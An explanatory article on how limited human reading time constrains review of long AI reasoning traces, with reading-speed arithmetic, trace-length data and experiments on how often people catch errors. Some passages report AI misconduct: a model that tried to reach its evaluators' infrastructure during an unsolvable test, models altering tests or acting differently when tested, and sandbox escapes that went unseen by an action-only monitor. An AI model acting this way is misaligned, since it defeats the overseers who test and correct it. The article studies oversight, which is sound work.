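# Human attention as a limit on reviewing long AI reasoning traces

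## What it means to review a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is the text that an AI model writes while working towards an answer, before or between the outputs its user sees. Developers, government testers and outside researchers have people read these traces to find reasoning errors, false claims, cheating and other unwanted behavior. Traces have grown much longer in recent years, but the time competent readers have for them has barely increased, so people now read only a small part of what models write.

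Language models read text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and write it one token at a time. A model that goes straight to its answer cannot try an approach, notice that it fails and start again. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, says that a model given room to reason restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that do not hold up. This takes computing. Researchers call the computing a model uses to produce an answer inference-time compute, to distinguish it from the computing used in training, and customers can adjust the amount. OpenAI offers effort settings from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every setting. Its models write anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

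Here is a short invented trace. A user asks how many patients a clinic can see in a day if three nurses are each on duty for seven hours, one of which is a break, and each nurse sees a patient every 20 minutes. The model writes:

> Three nurses at 7 hours each makes 21 hours. One patient every 20 minutes is 3 an hour, so 21 × 3 = 63 patients. Wait, the 7 hours include an hour off, and I counted it as work. That leaves 6 hours each, 18 hours in all, and 18 × 3 = 54. Check with a single nurse: 6 × 3 = 18 patients, and three nurses see 54. The answer is 54.

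The user then sees "54 patients". The model mistakenly counted the break as working time and got 63, then immediately corrected the mistake. The trace is about 75 words, or 100 tokens. A trace of 27,000 tokens is 270 times as long and takes a person about 85 minutes to read once. A mistake in the middle of it may not be followed by a "Wait" that marks it.

Developers call a model an agent when it can also act, for instance by searching the web or running code. An agent's reasoning trace is one part of a larger record called the transcript, which also includes actions, tool results and messages. In a minimal example from Anthropic, the transcript records a user asking about the weather in Paris and the model reasoning, calling a weather tool, receiving "20°C, sunny" and replying. In a long run, the reasoning can be scattered among hundreds of tool calls, and the reader has to go back and forth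 between what the model wrote and what it then did.

### Five jobs that go by the name of review

A fault is whatever the reviewer is meant to find, so the same trace can be faulty for one reviewer and sound for another.

Some reviewers label steps for training. They read the trace in order and mark every step right or wrong, so they can't skip any. Developers use the marks to train the model that wrote the trace or a separate model that scores reasoning. In the clinic trace, a labeller would mark the 63 as wrong and the correction as right.

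Checking an answer is less demanding than labelling a trace, because the checker only needs to know whether 54 is correct and can redo the sum without reading the trace. The trace becomes more useful when the answer is a long proof or a diagnosis that nobody can quickly work out again. A checker and a labeller can also reach opposite verdicts. If the model had made two mistakes that cancelled out, the checker would pass the answer, but the labeller would still mark the mistakes.

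Auditing, monitoring and investigating concern how a model behaves more than whether its calculations are correct. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government, published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on these activities. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis.

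In an audit, which takes place before release, testers put the model into prepared situations, some designed to tempt it into misconduct, and search the transcripts for signs of aims its developer did not intend.

Monitoring takes place while a model is in use, and other models now do most of the first reading. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call AI monitors the main oversight of developers' internal agents. OpenAI described such a system for its own coding agents in March 2026. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, a model reads the full transcript within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and people see only the interactions it flags as problems. This review happens too late to block an action during the session, but people can still follow up on it.

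An investigation starts from an incident and works backwards. In one incident at UK AISI, staff accidentally misconfigured a test of hacking skills, making it impossible to solve. The model under test wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure, and a security alert went off. Investigators need the transcript to learn why a model acted and what else it tried, because an alert of that kind cannot show either.

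Taylor and colleagues expect oversight to become harder, and they identify more than twenty ways it could. A model may change its behaviour when it detects that it is being tested, which already threatens the validity of some audits. Monitoring depends heavily on models reasoning in readable text, and a latent reasoning architecture, in which a model reasons in internal states without writing anything down, would remove that text. Future systems may also store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their weights (the numbers set by training) between sessions. This would affect investigators most, because the system they examine might no longer be quite the one that acted.

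These are forecasts, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning at all. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also acknowledges that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. But measurements since then are consistent with the forecasts. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests of models before release that many of the properties that make monitoring effective were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

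### Why people read the trace as well as the answer

The answer "54 patients" looks the same whether the model reasoned well or guessed. The difference matters more with agents. A program can pass all its tests because the agent fixed the bug or because it altered the tests, and the trace may show which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* ("chain of thought" is another name for the reasoning trace) found that monitoring only actions and outputs did far worse than monitoring the trace.

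A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many dependent steps before it has to write something down and read it back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that long chains of reasoning must therefore pass through the written trace. People can then see this reasoning, but they may not understand it, and the trace can still leave out or misdescribe what the model did.

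Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's December tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

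UK AISI also tested what a monitor misses when it has no trace to read. Researchers had models try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the sandbox with the weakest defenses, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

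OpenAI found that misbehaviour became easier for a monitor to detect as models wrote more reasoning, but longer traces also take more work for a human to read.

Most people who use these models never get to read a trace. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its newest models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for that summary. Anthropic also sends the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that the customer's software can send it back on the next turn without anyone reading it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and provides summaries on request. Google outputs only summaries from its Gemini models but charges for the full reasoning. The people who can read the trace itself are therefore the developer, outsiders to whom the developer grants access, and users of models that show their full reasoning, such as Kimi K2 Thinking.

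### Counting faults and catches

In an invented example, a developer collects 1,000 traces and runs them through a filter, an automated system (usually another model) that scores traces and selects which ones people see. The filter flags 65 traces, and a human reviewer reads all of them.

| | All traces | Filter flags | Reviewer marks as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Sound | 980 | 49 | 5 |
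| Total | 1,000 | 65 | 17 |

The fault rate is the share of traces that contain a fault, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of faulty traces that the filter flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are faulty, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The hit rate is the share of faulty traces that the human reviewer recognises as faulty after reading them, here 12 of 16, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound traces that a filter or a reviewer marks as faulty, here 49 of 980, or 5%, for the filter and 5 of 49, or about 10%, for the reviewer.

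The filter flags only 5% of sound traces and catches 80% of faulty ones, but its precision is low because sound traces outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1. Most of the traces it flags are therefore sound. The reviewer recognises 75% of the faulty traces that the filter flags, so together they catch 60% of all faulty traces.

In practice, nobody knows the split of 20 and 980 in the "All traces" column. Staff learn about the four faulty traces that the filter missed only if they find them another way. UK AISI had this problem with a filter for cheating in its evaluations. Staff revised the filter several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples of cheating they had found by hand. They still presented its counts as a lower bound.

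### The attention budget

The attention budget is the hours of competent human reading available for review in a given period. A plan for review fits the budget only if

**traces selected × minutes per trace × readings per trace ≤ minutes available**

A reviewer who reads for 30 hours (1,800 minutes) a week, at 85 minutes per trace, can read 21 traces once or 10 traces twice each week. Reading the 65 flagged traces in the table once would take 5,525 minutes, or about three weeks. Reading all 1,000 would take 47 weeks, and the developer would have collected many more by then.

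Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, described this kind of scarcity in a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces the main passages. After his neighbours bought a pair of rabbits, Simon observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information consumes attention as rabbits consume lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon added that most of the burden of information falls on whoever receives it. This fits reasoning traces well, because the developer pays once for the computing behind a 27,000-token trace, while every person who reads it spends another 85 minutes. Simon also argued that a new information system relieves people only if it absorbs more of what they would otherwise have received than it produces. A filter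 that flags nearly everything fails that test, and so does a tool that writes a long report on every trace.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a gap between the oversight that AI work demands and the oversight that people can give, and suggests two ways it might narrow. AI that takes over routine coding and experiments could free researchers to do more oversight, and more capable systems might make fewer errors and so need less of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that review capacity is unlikely to scale with the volume of AI output and that people look less closely as their trust in AI grows. The pessimistic view of capacity seems stronger, because a researcher who now spends a tenth of the week on review can increase those hours at most tenfold, while the volume of traces has no such limit.

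That leaves the terms on the left of the inequality, and reducing any of them makes the review less thorough. If reviewers select fewer traces, the others go unread. If they spend fewer minutes on each, by skimming or reading a summary, they may miss a fault in the part they skipped. If only one person reads each trace instead of two, no colleague has the chance to notice what the first reader overlooked.

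Whether a reviewer can read fewer traces or spend less time on each depends on the job. An investigator has little choice about which traces to read, because they are the ones involved in the incident, but there are usually few enough to read several times. A labeller who must judge every step cannot save much time on any one trace. A team that monitors a product in daily use can read almost none of the traffic, so what they find depends almost entirely on which traces they select.

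The inequality covers only the time that review takes. The number of faulty traces a reviewer recognises is the number of traces read, times the share that are faulty, times the hit rate. At the rates in the table, a reviewer who spends the week reading 21 randomly chosen traces has less than an even chance of reading a faulty one. If the same reviewer reads 21 flagged traces, about five will be faulty and the reviewer will recognise about four of them. The filter makes the week's reading roughly twelve times as productive, but reading more flagged traces will not uncover the four faulty ones that the filter missed.

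## How long traces are and how long they take to read

The reading time of a trace follows from a short formula:

**minutes = tokens × words per token ÷ words per minute × number of readings**

At three quarters of a word per token, 27,000 tokens come to 20,250 words. Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so one reading takes about 85 minutes (20,250 ÷ 238) and two take about 2 hours and 50 minutes. These times don't include stopping to redo a sum or look something up, so 85 minutes is a lower bound for anyone who reads the whole text and checks it.

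### How fast people read

The average of 238 words a minute comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the 27,000-token trace takes a slow reader 116 minutes and a fast one 68. People who read English as a second language are slower on average.

Many older sources give 300 words a minute as the normal reading speed. Part of the evidence for this came from students who read 30-word paragraphs, written at primary-school level, for less than two minutes. Training is unlikely to help reviewers read much faster, because the eye sees only seven or eight letters clearly each time it stops, and it stops four or five times a second. A rough calculation from those limits gives about 280 words a minute. People who read faster than 1,000 words a minute lose much of the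 meaning.

Speed also depends on what the reader is trying to do. The review covers the work of Carver, a reading researcher who proposed this idea, and tests in which students had to find a word that didn't fit the meaning of a paragraph.

| What the reader does | Words per minute | Time for 27,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scans for particular words (Carver) | 650 | 31 minutes |
| Skims for ideas (Carver) | 450 | 45 minutes |
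| Reads non-fiction silently (average) | 238 | 85 minutes |
| Spots wrong words (Michigan test) | 212 | 96 minutes |
| Learns for a multiple-choice test (Carver) | 200 | 101 minutes |
| Memorises (Carver) | 138 | 147 minutes |
| Spots wrong words (Minnesota test, 1978) | 130 | 156 minutes |

Brysbaert finds no evidence for separate reading gears beyond the difference between reading and scanning. The rates for learning and memorising may therefore reflect pauses and rereading more than a slower way of reading, but a reviewer who pauses and rereads still needs that time.

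Spotting wrong words is the closest of these tasks to review. On an easier test of the same kind, used by the psychologist Tinker, students read about 309 words a minute. Tinker objected to the Michigan and Minnesota tests because they forced students to trade speed against accuracy. Reviewers of reasoning traces face the same trade-off, so the slower speeds from those two tests are more useful here. Even those speeds may be too fast for review, because the students knew that each paragraph contained one wrong word, usually near the end.

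These rates don't apply to code or mathematics. Programmers usually measure code review in lines, and a common rule of thumb is a few hundred lines an hour at most. If a line takes ten tokens, 27,000 tokens of code are 2,700 lines, and at 300 lines an hour a careful review takes nine hours. A single rate would be misleading for mathematical proofs, because some lines follow immediately from the previous one and others may take an afternoon to confirm. Code and formulas also contain fewer words per token than prose, so adjusting the reading-time calculation for this shortens the estimate even though the text is slower to read.

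### How long the traces are

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, counts the tokens each model writes during a set of tests called the Intelligence Index. Its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes an average of 27,000 output tokens per task at its maximum effort setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 writes 78,000 and gets the same score.

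Output tokens are the model's reasoning, its answer and its instructions to tools, so the reasoning trace alone is somewhat shorter than 27,000 tokens. They do not include what the tools return, such as web pages or file contents, which can make up most of an agent's transcript.

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SearchAuditBench, a collection of 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer questions by searching the web. The average run contains 65,100 tokens, of which 49,100 are tool results and 15,300 are reasoning.

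Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *INTERLOCK*, generated office-style tasks, such as closing a payroll or planning a training schedule, and had two open models attempt them. Across 32,370 completed runs, the average record was 84,293 tokens long, with 42 tool calls. They trained each model on 8,957 of its own successful runs, which contained about 154 million tokens of the model's own writing, or about 17,000 per run. That is roughly a fifth of the average record, though the two figures cover different sets of runs.

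Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a much longer run, in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 generated 13 million tokens while trying to produce a machine-learning paper.

| Text | Tokens | One reading at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, average output per index task | 27,000 | 85 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, average output per index task | 78,000 | 4.1 hours |
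| SearchAuditBench, average transcript | 65,100 | 3.4 hours |
| SearchAuditBench, reasoning only | 15,300 | 48 minutes |
| Interlock, average transcript | 84,300 | 4.4 hours |
| Interlock, model's own writing in a successful run | 17,000 | 54 minutes |
| A text of one million tokens | 1,000,000 | 52 hours |
| The research run | 13,000,000 | about 680 hours |

A reviewer could save two and a half hours on an average search run by reading only the reasoning and skipping the tool results. But many of the faults in these runs are visible only when the reasoning is compared with the tool results. In a quarter of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in something the agent had retrieved. Someone who reads only the reasoning may see a confident argument for the wrong answer and never learn that the agent had retrieved the right one. Stopping early also risks missing errors, because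 46% of the decisive ones came in the last third of the run.

Averages also hide large differences between runs. In SearchAuditBench, the mean length ranges from 24,000 tokens for one model (76 minutes of reading) to 118,300 for another (more than six hours). In Interlock, half the runs are shorter than 74,400 tokens, but one in twenty exceeds 171,500 and takes at least nine hours to read. A reviewer who sets aside an afternoon for each run will finish a typical one but regularly run out of time on the long ones.

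Adding up the input tokens on a bill would overstate a trace's length, because the model receives the earlier conversation again at every turn. Hao and colleagues counted each message once, which is the right count for a human reader.

A reviewer who reads 30 hours a week would need almost 23 weeks to finish the 680 hours of reading from the research run. The main agent delegated most of the work to other agents, which generated 89% of the tokens. Reading only the main agent's share would take about 75 hours, but the reviewer would then depend on its account of what the others had done. The total is uncertain. Pilditch and colleagues counted 14.5 million tokens when they divided the run's tokens among its activities, and that count would add about 80 hours to the reading time. They also mention evaluations that produce billions of tokens, and reading one billion would take the same reviewer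 35 years.

### What reading costs

OpenAI charges $50 for a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra. Reading them takes 52 hours, which costs about $2,600 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. The reading would cost the same as the tokens at a wage of about 95 cents an hour.

The gap is smaller for a whole task, because the customer also pays for the model's input. Artificial Analysis puts the full cost of an average index task at $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. Reading the 27,000 tokens of output costs $71 at the same assumed wage, about 22 times as much as having the model do the task.

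The cost of getting a given result from a model has been falling fast. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that it drops five- to tenfold each year. The price per token can still rise, and GPT-6 Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers don't necessarily spend less, since they also move on to larger models and harder tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or gone up even as each unit of performance became cheaper. Human reading has no similar source of savings. A developer who spends the same amount on a cheaper model each year gets more text, but a reviewer must still be paid for 52 hours to read each million tokens.

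GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, which is the main economic argument for having models do the first reading.

### From reading to reviewing

The best test of these lower bounds would be records of the hours experts spent marking long traces step by step. Such records are hard to find, but the annotation of SearchAuditBench gives some idea of the burden. Four researchers, each with more than a year's experience studying AI agents, labelled all 1,243 runs. Reading every run once in full would have taken about 4,250 hours, or 35 weeks for each researcher at 30 hours a week. The workload may have been larger, because the collection keeps only failures for which an annotator could find the decisive error in the transcript.

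A language model first proposed where the error might be, with reasons, and the annotators confirmed, corrected or discarded its proposals. Only one person labelled each case. Liang and colleagues thus reduced both the minutes per trace and the number of readings per trace. That made the project feasible, but the labels are no evidence that people can read 1,243 such transcripts unaided.

The annotators' task also shows why one reading is often not enough. They had to mark the earliest decision that led the run to fail. A reader can rarely recognise that decision when they first see it, because its consequences appear later. After the decisive error, the agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls and generated 47% of their tokens. A reviewer who notices at the end that the answer is wrong, and then rereads everything since the error, does almost one and a half readings, which raises the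 time for an average run from 3.4 hours to about five.

Review time may grow faster than trace length, depending on which steps have to be checked against each other. If each step needs checking only against the one before it, a trace twice as long takes twice as long to check. If any step may contradict any earlier step, the number of possible contradictions grows roughly with the square of the length, from 4,950 pairs of steps in a 100-step trace to 19,900 in a 200-step trace. Reviewers don't compare every pair, but with a longer trace they have to remember more or go back more often.

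In one Interlock payroll task, for example, both runs that Hao and colleagues examined deducted tax at 19.5% from an extra payment of $96, although a rule in the task's files required 22%. The recorded payment of $77.28 looks as plausible as the correct $74.88. To find the error, a reader has to connect a number in one file with a rule in another, and the two may be many pages apart in the transcript.

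Longer runs in Interlock also tended to come from tasks with more conditions for the result to meet. The rank correlation between the number of conditions and the length of the run was a modest 0.34. (A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when neither predicts the other.) This suggests that some of the extra length reflects extra checking for a reviewer, as well as extra reading. The number of files supplied with a task hardly predicted length.

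There is also evidence that models write longer traces for decisions that people find harder. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) showed 1,854 American adults pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a content policy. Three models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, judged the same pairs. People took longer over the pairs on which the models wrote more reasoning tokens.

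The relationship between reasoning length and human decision time was weak in practical terms. An increase of one standard deviation in reasoning tokens, a typical amount of variation between pairs, was associated with just over one extra second of decision time. For Grok 4, that increase was about 1,800 tokens, which would take nearly six minutes to read. On the harder pairs, where both posts used the same slur or neither used one, the models' traces grew proportionally more than decision time. People took 4.5 seconds longer, about 40% of their median time, while reasoning tokens rose by about 60% of the median for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100% for o3 and 280% for Grok 4.

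Davidson timed people making the decision themselves, and none of them read a trace. The experiment therefore cannot show how review time changes with length. It does allow a comparison between reviewing a decision and simply making it again:

| | Average reasoning tokens | Time to read them | Average time for a person to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 303 | 57 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 898 | 2.8 minutes | 15 seconds |
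| Grok 4 | 1,600 | 5 minutes | 15 seconds |

Reading the trace would take between four and twenty times as long as deciding from scratch. For a small judgement of this kind, a reviewer who only wants to know whether the answer is right is better off looking at the posts than reading the trace. Reading the trace becomes more worthwhile when the work would take a person hours or days.

When the parts of a trace have to agree with each other, review time probably rises faster than length, because the reviewer also has to go back more often. The formula can account for this through the number of readings. If a trace doubles in length and needs two readings instead of one, review time quadruples. But neither the search runs nor the moderation experiment measures how quickly the number of readings grows with length, and for traces full of routine or repeated work it may not grow at all.

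### Whether traces are getting longer

As models improve, their traces for a fixed task often get shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort wrote about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. That December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. Reading all of that output once would take about 2,260 hours for o4-mini and 260 hours for GPT-5.2.

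GPT-6 Astra continued this pattern. According to Artificial Analysis, it used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks at maximum effort, and its overall coding score was higher. On a separate set of professional tasks, it took 24 turns per task, compared with its predecessor's 45, but its results were somewhat worse.

A new model can be less concise than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) also tested Claude Fable 5.1 against Fable 5 and found that at maximum effort the newer model scored higher but wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. The effort setting affected length more than the change of model did. Over the whole index, Fable 5.1 wrote 13.1 million tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at maximum effort, about 11 times as many, while its score rose from 58 to 66. Reading the additional tokens would take almost 6,900 hours. A developer who plans to have people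 review the traces might reasonably prefer a lower setting, provided the shorter traces still contain enough reasoning to check.

The tasks are also getting longer, and harder tasks often need more steps. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

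A horizon of 27 hours refers to the time a person would need to do the task, not how long the model works or how long its trace takes to read. The model may finish much sooner, and two models with the same horizon can write very different numbers of tokens. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* even estimates time horizons for 14 models that were prevented from writing any reasoning before their answers, using the time people needed to solve the same questions. Epoch AI notes that this ability to reason without writing appears to be growing exponentially, which could shorten traces.

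The horizons are also less certain than the trend. METR normally averages the times of the people who completed a task successfully, but for long tasks the human time is more often estimated than measured. Cotra (2026) pointed this out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, when METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people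 for the harder tasks, which the analysis did not test.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Since human time is such an uneven measure of difficulty for the model, it is unlikely to reliably predict how much the model writes.

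Time horizons are still useful for deciding whether to read a trace or redo the work. A person can read about 510,000 tokens in 27 hours. If an agent completes a task that would take a person 27 hours, and its transcript is shorter than that, reading it once is faster than redoing the task. If the transcript must be read three times, the limit falls to 170,000 tokens. One in twenty Interlock runs exceeded that length, though their tasks were much less ambitious.

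By definition, a model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, so anyone assigning such tasks should expect many faulty transcripts. Passing METR's checks does not guarantee good work, either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when METR assesses their work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm.

The average trace could therefore get longer or shorter. Task length on METR's measure grows about tenfold in a year, while the number of tokens needed to reach one particular FrontierMath score fell almost ninefold in eight months. These trends can't be combined to find the net effect, because they concern different tasks and the second compares only two models.

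The total amount of text is much more likely to grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. Higher token prices may explain some of that increase, but a 2.5-fold price rise accounts for less than two doublings.

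If agents wrote 4.6 times as much text and reading hours stayed the same, the share of the text that people could read would fall to about 22% of what it had been. Shorter traces would not change that share if agents wrote proportionally more of them.

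## What people notice when they read a trace

A reviewer who spends 85 minutes on a 27,000-token trace may still miss an error in it. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens by giving people traces or answers with known errors. People find most of the errors when the reasoning is a few steps of school arithmetic, but when the subject is too hard for them to check, they accept about half of the wrong answers, whether or not they can see the trace.

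### Planted errors in short traces

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people recruited in university classes to read reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5. The problems were school arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions that required combining facts from several texts. Participants saw each problem worked out in six formats, including a plain series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, a list of subproblems and a general template applied to the case. The researchers planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces and asked participants which step, if any, was wrong.

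The traces averaged only 3.8 steps. Across all six formats, participants judged faulty traces 173 times:

| | Judgements | Share of 173 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the trace | 163 | 94% |
| Also picked the right step | 109 | 63% |
| Also named the right type of error | 43 | 25% |

The 94% somewhat overstates how well participants spotted errors, because it includes ten answers of "I cannot determine" and 44 cases where the participant picked a sound step. Some of those 44 may have noticed a consequence of the error later in the trace. Others may have raised a false alarm on a trace that happened to be faulty, since participants also flagged 14% of the sound traces. A monitor who only needs to pass suspicious traces to a colleague can tolerate this, but a labeller who marks the wrong step produces bad training data.

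The format had little effect on whether people flagged a faulty trace, but a large effect on whether they found the error. Among participants who picked a step, 96% picked the right one in the plain series of steps, compared with 52% in the template format. The plain series of steps also had the fewest false alarms, with 8% of sound traces flagged, while the list of subproblems had the most, at 21%. Participants most often named the plan format as the most helpful overall, although they flagged 19% of its sound traces. These comparisons are rough because each format's results come from 24 to 46 judgements of faulty traces.

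A larger experiment found a lower detection rate. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to check ten solutions each to school maths problems and locate the error in any that were wrong. Each solution had four to seven steps. People who read the solutions as plain text found 73.5% of the errors and took about 65 seconds per solution, while those who used interactive displays did better. The errors were of nine kinds, including missing steps and wrong unit conversions, and some may be harder to spot than a wrong sum.

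Participants in both experiments had good reason to expect errors. More than 40% of the traces that Lim and colleagues showed were faulty, and Zhou and colleagues drew from 500 solutions, of which 450 were faulty. Reviewers in ordinary monitoring see far fewer faults, which makes them less likely to notice those that appear. The participants could also redo the arithmetic themselves, whereas people often use AI for work they can't easily check.

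### Answers that the reader cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. They deliberately chose problems that were too hard for the participants. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answers, while another also saw the full reasoning traces of DeepSeek R1, an open model.

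Participants rejected 46% of the wrong answers whether or not they saw the trace. Seeing the trace reduced the share of right answers they rejected from 40% to 25%. A summary of the trace raised the share of wrong answers they rejected to 49%, and a text that argued both for and against the answer raised it to 53%.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are correct. Their figures don't quite support this, because people who saw the trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. The result is still discouraging for reviewers, because reading the trace did not help participants catch more wrong answers. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

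It also left little time for reading. The researchers expected the whole session to take about 20 minutes, or at most two and a half minutes per problem. At average speed, a person can read about 600 words, or 800 tokens, in that time, so anyone with a longer trace had to skim it. The 46% therefore comes from hurried readers with limited knowledge of the subject. A physicist with more time would presumably do better.

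People can miss even a direct contradiction between an analysis and its conclusion. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and technology to judge 15 AI responses to questions from a critical-thinking test. Each response had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of them, the researchers left the analysis intact but made the conclusion wrong, so a participant who followed the analysis could see that it supported the opposite answer.

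| Length of the response | Wrong responses recognised | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% |

Friedman and colleagues see a possible "sweet spot" in the medium length. But there were only seven wrong responses across three lengths, so the result for each length depends on very few questions, which may have differed in other ways. The longest response was only 150 words, which takes less than 40 seconds to read. The experiment therefore gives little guidance on how long a trace should be. The low hit rates are more informative, since participants often trusted the analysis and then accepted the conclusion without checking that it followed.

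### Solving problems with a trace at hand

Most people who see a trace are trying to get something done, and reviewing the model's reasoning is at best a means to that. The largest of these experiments, reported in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), had 559 people solve ten logic problems, like those in American law school admission tests, with an AI assistant. One group saw only the assistant's answers, another saw a full reasoning trace before each answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer.

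| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People with the full trace solved 0.7 fewer problems than people with only the answer, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The researchers had chosen the problems so that the AI was right on exactly five of the ten, which means someone who copied every answer would score 5. The full-trace group came closest to that score. Its members thought they had done as well as everyone else, so they overestimated their scores the most. In all three groups, people's estimates of their own scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores, with correlations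 of about 0.1 or lower.

The full trace may not have caused the lower score, because the group that saw it also used a different model. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for the full traces and GPT-5 for the other two groups. They selected problems on which both models performed equally well, but this does not make the models' reasoning equally clear. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer, while the others saw it straight away. The comparison between answers and summaries is more reliable, because both groups used GPT-5. The summary increased people's trust in the AI without improving their scores.

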